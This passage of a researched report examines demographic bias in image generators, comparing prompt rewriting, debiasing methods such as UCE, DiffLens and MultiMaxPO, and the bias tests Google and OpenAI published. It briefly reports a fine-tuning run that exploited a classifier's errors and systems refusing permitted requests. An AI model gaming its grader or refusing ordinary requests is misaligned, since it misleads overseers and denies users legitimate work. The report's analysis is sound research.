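The Wikipedia result makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because the system searched for articles the same way the researchers did when they compiled the correct answers. The study also used only historical cases, so it can't show whether images from ordinary requests would stay as diverse with the extra step.

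Current products could do something similar, since ChatGPT's thinking mode can search the web before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes this search as a general improvement, though OpenAI tests separately for ahistorical output.

### What a new prompt leaves unchanged

Rewriting prompts doesn't require retraining the image model or access to its internals. A small company that rents an image model could therefore use the method and change its target within minutes. In Nizam and Davis's system, the language model added 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for each new prompt.

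Adding a demographic term to a prompt can change the person shown without removing stereotypes from the pose, clothes or setting, and the term can introduce stereotypes of its own. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background changed as well as the man. In another picture, describing a guitarist as Asian made the violinist beside him look Asian too, though the prompt didn't specify the violinist's ethnicity.

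Nizam and Davis leave side effects on clothing, setting and expression to future work, so their results can't show how common these effects are. Park and colleagues found that specifying one attribute can worsen the skew in another, so a prompt rewriter should choose gender, race and age together.

Rewriting can also override what the user wanted. Popular AI describes a study in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce a target image. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting reduced its advantage by 58%. The study tested rewriting in general rather than rewriting for diversity, but it shows that extra details can spoil a precise request.

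OpenAI's 2025 policy for GPT-4o images was to follow explicit preferences about who appears, according to the same article. The article cites an Adobe Firefly user who complained in September 2025 that historical illustrations showed unwanted demographic mixtures despite explicit instructions. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens or whether prompt rewriting caused it.

### Can users see the new prompt?

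Developers can often see the rewritten prompt. OpenAI tells them that when the chat model uses the image tool, it automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". In OpenAI's example, a request for a tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf comes back with an added sentence that makes both animals "cute and friendly". OpenAI's *Images* reference page also lists an optional field for the revised text in the company's separate image interface.

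Google discloses less. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriting tool that is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. Developers can turn it off, though this may reduce quality. If they leave it on, they receive the rewritten text only when the original prompt is shorter than 30 words, so they can't check what Google added to a longer prompt.

With xAI's image tool, the chat model also writes the prompt. The company directs developers who already have an exact prompt to a separate interface.

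OpenAI and Google both present prompt rewriting as a way to get better pictures, and neither of their guides explains whether it may add a gender or race. The guides are written for developers, so they don't show what users of the ChatGPT or Gemini apps can see.

Disclosing the full prompt may not reveal every adjustment for diversity. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o itself, and a developer could train such a model to vary the people it draws without changing the prompt. An outsider could detect this only by counting how often each demographic group appears in the images. When Balestri counted images made through OpenAI's API, almost every "human being" was a man, which suggests that any adjustment for gender had little effect on that prompt.

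## Can the model itself be corrected?

Prompt rewriting works around a model's associations without changing them. A developer with access to the model can also steer an image as it forms, adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, or change the model's weights, the values it learned during training. Outsiders can't do this with closed products, so most published tests use open models, often early versions of Stable Diffusion.

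### Steering images as they form

*Fair Diffusion* corrects images during generation. Ordinary guidance pushes each denoising step towards the prompt, and this method adds a second push, for example towards "female person" and away from "male person". The program picks the direction at random for each image, so about half should show women. A developer can change the odds, for instance to 70–30.

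The method needs no training, but someone must first compile a table of the words that should trigger correction, such as "firefighter". In a test on 150 occupations, the median share of women came within four percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that Stable Diffusion had depicted as mostly male and for those it had depicted as mostly female. The method did badly on "dishwasher", for which the model often generated the appliance, and instructions for non-binary people gave unstable results. Smith and colleagues note that such methods slow generation because they add calculations to every denoising step.

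Later methods relax some of these requirements. *FairGen* (2025) can guide images towards any mix the developer specifies, but it does not determine which mix is fair. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) needs no list of attributes. Its method sorts images into clusters by similarity and steers generation towards equal shares of each cluster. This could correct a bias nobody had thought of, but the clusters may not be demographic, and equal numbers of indoor and outdoor portraits would also count as success. The method also requires a UNet, the type of network used in early Stable Diffusion, while many newer generators use transformers.

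### Learning tokens from photographs

Some attributes are hard to put into words. A model may not distinguish between six names for skin tones, for example, but a developer can easily collect photographs of each tone. *ITI-GEN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used about 25 reference images for each category.

CLIP turns each reference image into a point, and the program averages the points for each category. The direction from one average to another represents the visual difference between the categories, such as light and dark skin. The program then learns three artificial tokens for each category, which it adds to the end of the prompt in place of words. It adjusts them until the difference between two categories' extended prompts points in the same direction as the difference between their images. A second rule keeps each extended prompt close in meaning to the original. To get an equal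 mix, the system generates the same number of images with each category's tokens.

Zhang and colleagues scored the distance from an equal split between two categories, where 0 is perfect and 0.69 means that every image fell into the same category. With tokens learned from reference images, the score for gender fell from 0.343 to almost 0, but writing the gender into the prompt worked nearly as well. For eyeglasses, the score fell from 0.375 to 0.0002 with the learned tokens and only to 0.371 with words. Reference images are therefore most useful for attributes that words convey badly. The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the method works, because CLIP helped to train the tokens and also labelled many of the results.

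Learning the tokens for one attribute took about five minutes on one graphics processor and left the model unchanged. Tokens learned with the prompt "a headshot of a person" also worked with prompts about professions. But the tokens can also encode other features of the reference images, such as clothing style, and they worked less well for combinations of closely linked attributes.

Two methods from 2026 adjust the prompt's representation without training the model. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) optimises that representation while the image is forming, and reports more balanced results on Stable Diffusion than other training-free methods. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) applied the approach to FLUX, a newer model. In tests with 100 images per profession, it made the people shown more varied, including for carpenters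 and judges, and one version kept the images nearly as true to the profession as before.

### Training towards a target

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) changed Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself through further training. Their program generates a batch of images for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. Suppose 20 of 24 electricians look male and the target is an equal split. The program finds the images that would need the least change to reach the target, and training pushes those faces towards looking female.

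Two further rules limit unwanted changes to the images. One penalises differences between each image and what the original model would have made from the same starting noise, especially in images that already fit the target. The other keeps the new faces realistic by comparing them with real ones. Training must then trace the result back through all the denoising steps. The exact calculation is unstable, because each step depends on the ones before it and small effects multiply, so Shen and colleagues used a simplified version that treats the steps separately.

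Training used 1,000 occupations, and testing used 50 others. Correcting gender alone reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women from 67 to 23 percentage points, roughly a change from an 84–16 split to 62–38. Correcting gender and race together reduced the gender gap to 16 points and the average gap between racial groups from 42 to 9. Each training run took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The developer must choose the groups and the target in advance and have a classifier that recognises them.

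The correction carried over less well to other kinds of prompt. On 40 occupation prompts with more varied styles and settings, such as an oil painting of a philosopher reading, the racial gap fell only from 39 to 30 points. The gap fell more in pictures of three people, from 44 to 19 points across all the faces.

The results also depend on which part of the system is trained. Shen and colleagues recommend changing the text encoder or adding learned tokens to the prompt. When they trained the image network instead, skin texture could get worse, and the training partly exploited the classifier's errors, producing some faces that were classified as the intended gender but still looked like the other gender to people.

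Fine-tuning also reduces bias in models that generate images as tokens. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) found more gender bias in three such models, which scored 0.87 to 0.90, than in Stable Diffusion, which scored 0.67. For one of the three, VILA-U, fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.27, and balanced preference optimisation lowered it to 0.25. These results are encouraging for chatbots with built-in image generation, though the models tested are small research models compared with the ones inside ChatGPT or Gemini.

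### Editing the weights with a formula

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, UCE, that calculates new weights directly instead of reaching them through the thousands of small adjustments used in training. UCE acts on cross-attention, the part of the generator where the forming image takes in information from the prompt. In cross-attention, one matrix turns each word's representation into a key, which determines where in the image the word has an effect, and another turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes.

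UCE edits both matrices in the same way. Let W₀ be the original matrix, W the new one, c the representation of a word and t the output the developer wants for it. The developer makes a list of words to edit, such as "doctor", and a list of words to keep as they are. The best W is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(edited) ‖Wc − t‖² + Σ(kept) ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

The first part measures how far the edited words are from their new targets. The second measures how far the kept words have moved from their old outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

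W = [Σ(edited) tcᵀ + Σ(kept) W₀ccᵀ] × [Σ(edited) ccᵀ + Σ(kept) ccᵀ]⁻¹

The first bracket pairs each edited word with its new output and each kept word with its old one. The second bracket records how the words' representations overlap, and its inverse corrects for that overlap. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version with a third term, which also protects other concepts and guarantees that the inverse exists.

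An example with single numbers shows the compromise. Suppose W₀ is 1, the edited word is represented by 1 and has a target output of 0.5, and the kept word is represented by 2. The formula gives W = (0.5 + 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.9. The edited word's output falls from 1 to only 0.9, and the kept word's output falls from 2 to 1.8. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the two words usually conflict much less, but editing "doctor" can still shift a closely related word such as "teacher".

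To correct a demographic skew, the developer sets the target to

t = W₀(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

where each a represents a group, such as "female", and each α determines how strongly to add it. Nobody knows the right values of α beforehand. The program therefore generates images, counts the groups using CLIP, adjusts the values and edits again. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the program moves it to the list of words to keep, so that later edits don't undo the correction.

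Calculating one UCE edit takes less than a minute, though generating the test images takes longer. Across 35 professions, the average gap between men and women fell from 67 to 22 points. The team judged the improvement in racial diversity only by looking at examples. The number of edits UCE can make is also limited. In a separate test that erased artists' styles, image quality held up after 100 erasures but collapsed after 500. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the method works on any model with this kind of linear cross-attention layer, not only Stable Diffusion.

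Shen and colleagues got a much worse result from UCE. On their 50 test occupations, the gender gap was still 59 points, compared with 23 for their own method. The two teams' gender measures are mathematically the same, and both teams found a gap of 67 points in the uncorrected model, so a difference in scoring can't explain the worse result. A likely reason is that UCE corrects the words on its list, while Shen and colleagues tested occupations they had left out of training. If so, UCE suits a developer who knows which prompts matter, but fine-tuning is better for covering prompts that nobody has listed.

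### Adjusting internal features

DiffLens, the method in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features inside the image generator that influence perceived gender, age or race. To correct a skew, it multiplies those features by a chosen number or adds a constant to them, then converts the result back into the generator's activations. It needs a trained autoencoder, a small classifier and about 1,000 generated images for each attribute.

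The DiffLens paper compares DiffLens with Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning on four occupations in Stable Diffusion. The table gives the distance from equal shares, so 0 means the shares are equal. For gender, the original model's score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90–10.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
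| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

The comparison for age is probably unfair to fine-tuning. The image-quality figures for fine-tuning are identical for all three attributes, which suggests that they come from a single model that was not trained to correct age. For race, fine-tuning did clearly better than DiffLens, and the DiffLens paper acknowledges that some racial features are hard to isolate. DiffLens did preserve image quality better.

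Correcting one bias without changing anything else is difficult because a single feature can be linked to several attributes. A side-on pose, for example, was linked to both gender and age because it often appeared in pictures of older men. Turning that feature down to get fewer men could therefore also change people's ages and poses.

### Rewarding a varied set of images

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high score, usually scores one image at a time. This doesn't reward the model for varying the people it shows, since a single portrait can't show every group. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiMaxPO, a method that scores a set of images together. For each group, it takes the score of the image that shows that group most clearly,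 then adds up these scores. An image earns credit only if it shows some group more clearly than the rest of the set does.

If each image clearly shows one group, the expected score for a set of k images is:

Σ [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

Here q is a group's share of the model's output, and each term is the chance that the group appears at least once. With two groups and two images, a 90–10 split scores 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18, and an equal split scores 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. With one image, every split scores exactly 1, so training on this score would not push the model toward any particular split.

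Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 neutral prompts about people and tested it on 200 occupations absent from those prompts. They ran the same test on several recent methods. FairImagen adjusts the prompt's representation, Weak Guidance steers generation, and a third uses reinforcement learning but assigns credit by counting labels. The fairness score covers five racial groups and is 1 when the groups have equal shares and 0 when every image shows the same group. FairFace, which was not used in the training, labelled the faces.

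| Method | Fairness score | Match with the prompt | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 0.494 | 0.222 | 0.784 |
| FairImagen | 0.516 | 0.152 | 0.731 |
| Reinforcement learning with counts | 0.561 | 0.222 | 0.784 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.156 | 0.733 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.225 | 0.793 |

Weak Guidance balanced the groups nearly as well as MultiMaxPO, but its images matched the prompts much less closely. Part of that loss may come from the test, because Onoda and colleagues ran FairImagen and Weak Guidance at the settings that scored highest on fairness. Milder settings might have reduced quality less.

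The fairness score pools all 200 occupations, so it doesn't show how segregated they remain. After correction, all five groups appeared among the 16 images for only 19% of occupations, up from 9% in the uncorrected model. The figure would be 86% if the model depicted the groups equally often. Many occupations evidently kept a strong racial default. Gains were also smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where the fairness score rose from 0.387 to 0.581.

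The comparison by Onoda and colleagues is one of the more useful ones, since few methods have been tested the same way. Smith and colleagues found no standard benchmark for corrections, and the code for some important methods was unavailable. They recommend measuring bias reduction, image quality, prompt-following, performance on unseen concepts and side effects together. Onoda and colleagues cover the first four fairly well. For side effects, they checked that the corrected model didn't add people to images for 80 prompts that mentioned none.

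### When fixing one bias leaves or worsens another

Balancing gender doesn't balance race. When Shen and colleagues corrected gender alone, the racial gap went from 42 to 44 points. When they corrected race alone, the gender gap rose from 67 to 74 points, though that increase is small compared with the variation between occupations. Correcting both at once fixed both gaps but made the people younger, with the share aged about 40 or over falling from 20% to 15%. Adding an explicit target of 25% for that age group raised its share to 24.8% without harming the other two corrections.

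Correcting one bias may worsen another because of what the model associates with each group. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, 48% of images of "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% for "a native american person". Adding more Native American people to pictures of doctors could therefore add mostly men. Developers can reduce this problem by setting targets for combinations, such as Native American women, but the number of combinations grows quickly as they include more attributes. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) instead assigns a priority to each of several biases, including some, such as body type, that most corrections ignore.

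A model can also be skewed in opposite directions for different prompts. FLUX.1-dev favoured one gender for neutral prompts about people and the other for occupations, so MultiMaxPO's training on neutral prompts did not improve the gender balance of occupations, but training on occupations did.

### When the prompt already names a group

A correction shouldn't change the images for a prompt that already specifies gender, such as "a male firefighter". Most of these tests use neutral prompts, so they can't show whether it does. The usual check that images match the prompt doesn't help, because a neutral prompt specifies no gender for the model to get wrong. Fair Diffusion's table might match the word "firefighter" in "a male firefighter" and push half the images towards women. UCE changes the response to "doctor", so it could also affect "a female doctor".

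Developers could test this with little effort by running Seshadri and colleagues' check before and after the correction. The check measures how often a model follows the gender stated in a prompt.

Historical prompts carry a similar risk. Onoda and colleagues warn that equal shares don't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. A retrained model has no separate step that checks the context before adding variety, so it could repeat Gemini's mistakes with historical soldiers even if nobody rewrites the prompt.

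### Stereotypes behind a balanced count

These methods mostly aim for equal numbers of faces across demographic groups. Shen and colleagues' classifier looks only at the face, so training with it does not push the model to change a stereotyped pose, uniform or room. They also note that face classifiers may disadvantage people with atypical features, and that their method does not address cultural defaults such as Western dishes for "appetizing food".

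Several methods change the gender or race of the person in a picture and deliberately keep the rest of the picture the same. This helps when the model places men and women in different scenes, because a woman who replaces a man in an operating theatre stays in the operating theatre. But if every picture of a doctor shows the same expensive Western hospital, changing the doctor's race doesn't correct the assumption that doctors work in such hospitals.

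### Training on more varied pictures

All these methods work only with what a model can already draw. MultiMaxPO can't introduce a group that the model never generates, because there is no image of that group to reward. If the compression step discards details of rare skin tones or facial structures, as Smith and colleagues suspect, steering the generator won't bring them back. The most basic remedy is more varied training pictures, which could address both problems if the developer also retrains the compression network.

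A balanced training set would need few pictures by the standards of existing datasets, but some of them would be very hard to find. FairFace distinguishes two genders, seven racial groups and nine age ranges, which makes 126 combinations. A hundred pictures of each combination in each of 1,000 occupations would come to 12.6 million, about 0.2% of the size of LAION-5B. Each further attribute, such as disability, multiplies the total, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to collect data balanced on every attribute of interest.

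Balancing the training pictures by gender may not be enough, because captions tend to state gender when it is unusual for the job. The developer would also have to balance the pictures whose captions don't mention gender.

To test this remedy at full scale, a developer would have to train the same large model twice, once on ordinary data and once on balanced data. Gandikota and colleagues say such training is expensive and the effects of curating data are hard to predict, because removing one kind of content can introduce new biases. OpenAI did train paired versions of GLIDE, but only to study its safety filter. *Fair Diffusion* also objects that each definition of fairness would need its own dataset and model. A developer who switched the target from equal shares to workforce statistics would have to train again, whereas steering during generation requires only changing the odds.

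The clearest evidence that training on a balanced dataset could work comes from *Stay Fair!*. In its coloured-digit experiment, a small model closely matched the mix in its training data at the lowest guidance setting. A large image generator might not match a balanced dataset as closely, because pictures of people are far more complex than digits.

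## What did developers test before commercial release?

In spring 2022, Google and OpenAI each had an image model that its staff knew was biased. Google published a paper about its model, Imagen, but let nobody outside the company use it. OpenAI gave a few hundred people access to DALL·E 2, on condition that they didn't use it commercially. Both companies later put image generation into public products.

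### Why Google withheld Imagen

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) described a small internal assessment of Imagen. The model tended to draw people with lighter skin, and its pictures of professions tended to follow Western gender stereotypes. The team also found social and cultural biases in pictures of activities, events and objects. They gave no counts and left a thorough analysis to later work.

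Imagen also drew people less convincingly than other subjects. Raters saw a generated image next to a real photograph and chose the one that looked more real. Raters who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the generated image half the time. They picked it about 39% of the time overall, and about 44% of the time when the researchers excluded captions that mentioned people.

Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo. Saharia and colleagues mentioned harassment and misinformation as risks, but most of their argument concerned the training data. Google had trained Imagen on about 460 million image-text pairs from its internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION-400M. The team cited Birhane and colleagues' audit of LAION-400M when they judged Imagen unsuitable for public use.

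Google's 2022 Imagen paper, "Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding," said developers had to address "a multitude of data challenges" before such models could safely go into products. It also warned against building any tool for users without close attention to what the training data contained. It called for better tests of social and cultural bias, and for a way of releasing models that allowed outside audits without unrestricted access. The paper set no thresholds for these conditions, so nobody could later check whether Google had met them. Google added Imagen 2 to Gemini 21 months after the paper came out.

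### DALL·E 2 from preview to paid product

According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2 in February 2022, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. OpenAI gave access to about 400 people at first, including its own staff, board members, academics and artists. It also published examples of the model's gender and racial bias, including its pictures of lawyers and flight attendants.

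This was more cautious than the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier text model, which some companies could use commercially while researchers were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told Vox in 2021 that the company might change that practice for future models.

OpenAI's conditions for wider access were vaguer than Google's. It added users as it learned more about the model and "gained confidence in our safety systems", as its *DALL·E 2* product page later put it. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May and that OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic images with faces while it worked on the model's biases.

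Jang also reported that fewer than 0.05% of the downloaded or publicly shared images had been flagged as possible policy violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than 15 images in 100,000. That rate is reassuring about violent or sexual pictures, but it has little bearing on demographic bias, because a picture of a male doctor breaks no content rule even if the model never produces a female one.

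Commercial use began nine weeks later, on 20 July. OpenAI invited a million people from its waiting list, offered about 460 images for $15, and gave users the right to sell what they made (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It listed its preparations under four headings: curbing misuse, preventing harmful images, reducing bias and monitoring. For bias, it cited the diversity technique it had just introduced.

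The published evidence that the change worked was OpenAI's own evaluation, which found a twelvefold increase in reports of diverse people but gave no baseline. OpenAI didn't publish the share of women or of any racial group in the images, before or after the change. By the time it started selling images, it had acted to reduce the bias but hadn't shown how much remained.

The new commercial rights also covered images from the preview, so users could now sell the more than 3 million they had made before OpenAI introduced the technique. Many of these won't have shown people, but any that did came from the uncorrected system.

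Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, gave Vox two reasons for launching the preview despite the known bias: real use reveals problems that nobody predicts, and some researchers wanted to release the model because competitors were catching up. The first is a good argument for a small trial but a weaker one for paid access, because OpenAI already knew about the gender and racial bias and could have measured it without customers.

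### Google's tests of Imagen 3

Google published much fuller results in *Imagen 3* (2024), its report on the model that brought pictures of people back to Gemini after the six-month pause. The developers tested the model for demographic skew using generic prompts for pictures of people. A separate team, whose results informed the release decision, also tested for skew by generating 100 images for each of 140 professions, using test data that Google kept separate from the training data.

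| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompts: perceived men | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Generic prompts: three lightest Monk skin tones | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Generic prompts: two darkest Monk skin tones | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Generic prompts: aged 30 or under | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| Generic prompts that gave only one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Generic prompts that gave only one skin-tone band | 25.9% | 19.7% |
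| Generic prompts that gave only one age band | 36.2% | 25.9% |
| Professions: perceived women | 30% | 36% |
| Professions: three lightest Monk skin tones | 71% | 59% |
| Professions: two darkest Monk skin tones | 0% | 0.3% |
| Professions: women who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| Professions: men who looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |

The biggest improvement was in the share of prompts that produced only one gender, which fell from half to about 15%. Men's overall share fell by only five points, so many of these prompts may have gone from all men to nearly all men. Google didn't report how many images it generated per generic prompt, and this measure depends heavily on that number.

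The measure does avoid a weakness of pooled counts that Google also points out, which is that all-male and all-female prompts can cancel out.

The two teams' results broadly agree, which is some reassurance that the developers hadn't simply tuned the model to their own test. Representation of skin tones improved but was still heavily skewed. Assuming the software classified all 14,000 profession images, only about 42 showed someone with one of the two darkest tones. Women still looked much younger than men across the same professions.

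Google was much less specific about historical accuracy, the problem behind the Gemini pause. It looked for images that contradicted a demographic term in the prompt, or the known make-up of a historical or cultural group. It reported that the model "matched user expected behavior", but not how many prompts it tried or how many failed.

Google compared Imagen 3's image quality with that of Imagen 2 and four models from other companies, collecting 366,569 human ratings. It compared Imagen 3's demographic skew only with Imagen 2's. A Google DeepMind council reviews the test results before each launch, but the company didn't publish what result would have stopped this one, and the only visible standard was improvement on the previous model.

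These results also don't describe the Gemini app, because Google tested the image model and warned that products built on it might perform differently. The difference can be large. In the profession test, Imagen 2 drew almost nobody with the darkest skin tones, yet the Gemini app that used it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers. This suggests that another part of the product added the diversity, perhaps by rewriting the prompt, though the soldier images didn't come from the profession test.

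Google described several steps it took to address the data problems that Saharia and colleagues had raised in 2022. It removed unsafe, violent and AI-generated images, gave less weight to near-duplicates, used Gemini models to write extra captions, and reviewed how the data represented people. It didn't publish the review's findings or say who appears in the data, so outsiders can't tell whether these steps solved the problems.

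### OpenAI's tests of 4o image generation

OpenAI published its most detailed demographic results in March 2025, when it added an image generator to GPT-4o. In the addendum to the model's system card, OpenAI compared the new generator with DALL·E 3. One set of prompts asked for a single person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and another for a group, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and labelled the people in the images automatically.

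| Share of people | One person, DALL·E 3 | One person, 4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
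| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI concluded that 4o was less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. Its summary scores did improve, but 4o showed a smaller share of Asian people. The combined share of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people fell from 7% to 4% in prompts for one person and from 13% to 7% in prompts for groups. The East Asian share alone fell by more than two-thirds in both sets of prompts. The share of white people also fell, and a rise in the share of Black people offset most of that decrease.

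The next table shows how much the images for a given prompt varied, with entropy again running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | One person, DALL·E 3 | One person, 4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
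| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The figures for groups are high partly because each picture shows more people. Twenty pictures of three workers show 60 people, and the prompt counts as mixed if even one of them is a woman.

For single people, OpenAI reported that 46% of prompts gave both genders, with an entropy of 0.27. The other prompts gave the same gender in all 20 images. If 4o had drawn 79% men for every prompt, about 99% of prompts would have given both genders, and the entropy would have been 0.74. OpenAI didn't explain how it combined the prompts, but most of the variation is probably between prompts, with some giving nearly all men and others nearly all women. If the 0.27 is an average over prompts, the mixed ones typically gave about 17 images of one gender and three of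 the other.

Race varied more within each prompt. The pooled shares for 4o imply an entropy of about 0.53 over seven categories, compared with a reported 0.36. Without results for each prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which jobs or descriptions had the strongest defaults.

The DALL·E 3 figures also seem inconsistent with OpenAI's 2023 account, in which the company described the people in the model's trial images as mostly white, young and female. In the 2025 test, 86% of DALL·E 3's images of one person showed a man. The prompts may explain the difference, because early users wrote the trial prompts, while the later test used prompts chosen to leave demographics unspecified. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions between the two.

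The two documents also measure different things. The scores OpenAI published in 2023 were for ChatGPT's rewritten prompts, which the image model might not have followed. The 2025 test counted the people in the finished pictures.

OpenAI released the new generator while acknowledging that it still favoured men. The company said there was no single correct balance of gender or race, and set no minimum score. It planned to add more varied examples to the later stages of training over the following months. It named the share of mixed prompts and the entropy as its key measures of progress on gender. Eventually, it aimed to match the people in underspecified images to each user's location.

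### OpenAI's test for ahistorical output

A separate test used prompts that imply who should appear, such as "The founding fathers" or "A stereotypical Indian person". The people's perceived attributes matched the expected ones 97% of the time for 4o and 92% for DALL·E 3. The newer model, 4o, also gave more varied results on the open prompts, so accuracy and variety don't necessarily conflict.

OpenAI described the test as saturated, meaning it has little room left to show improvement, but a 97% score still leaves three mismatches in every hundred images. The company didn't publish the number of images. The five-point difference could be due to chance with 100 images per model, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

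The test would have been useful to Google before February 2024, though it covers only one of Gemini's two faults. It leaves out prompts that name a group, so it can't detect whether a system refuses to draw a white veterinarian, for example. OpenAI did measure unnecessary refusals. The full system avoided them for 85.6% of the permitted requests written by outside testers and for 99.3% of those based on real-world use. But OpenAI did not report these results by the group named in the prompt, and the averages could be high even if the system often refused requests for a small group.

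### The model cards of late 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's next major image cards don't show whether its planned improvements worked. The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains no demographic results. It covers policy violations, biological risk and provenance (ways of tracing an image to the system that made it). When OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 22% of the 3,112 images made in the standard mode broke the rules before filtering, and the filters missed 27 of the violating images. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the model's images could help a novice, so OpenAI applied stricter safeguards.

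The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has no test for demographic bias either. OpenAI compared two new models with Images 2.0 in nine policy areas and tested the differences for statistical significance. The main model showed the user a forbidden image for 1.09% of the test prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. One of the nine areas is hate, but its prompts are meant to elicit hateful pictures, so a model that depicts every doctor as a white man could still get a perfect score.

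Google's cards changed in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) contain many quality scores, including comparisons with competitors' models, but no counts of how often different demographic groups appear in generated images. The limitations they list include blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but not demographic bias. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind had software rate the variety of styles in non-photographic images, but reported no such rating for the variety of people. It also recommends both models for "historically accurate scenes" without reporting how often the people in those scenes fit the period.

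| Model and date | Who appears when the prompt doesn't say | Demographics in historical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen, May 2022 (Saharia and colleagues) | Described without counts | No result |
| Imagen 3, August 2024 (*Imagen 3*) | Gender, age and skin tone | Described without a score |
| 4o image generation, March 2025 (OpenAI) | Gender, race and skin tone | 97% match |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 (Google DeepMind) | No result | No result |
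| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 (Google DeepMind) | No result | No result |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 (OpenAI) | No result | No result |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 (OpenAI) | No result | No result |

The table doesn't cover everything the two companies have published. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also lists cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, updated in June 2026, and Nano Banana 2.1, updated in October. The table also doesn't show what Adobe, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs, xAI or Chinese developers tested before selling their own generators.

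Google DeepMind and OpenAI may each have run demographic tests without publishing them. Google DeepMind mentions that staff outside the development team evaluated Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and such staff also ran the test of 140 professions for Imagen 3. The company refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Flash, on which the image model is based, for further safety details. OpenAI already had an automated test that it could have rerun on each new model.

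However, a business choosing an image generator can't use test results it hasn't seen, and it would be unwise to assume the problem has gone away. Balestri's audit found strong demographic defaults in GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI released after the 4o tests.

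## What do laws and official standards require?

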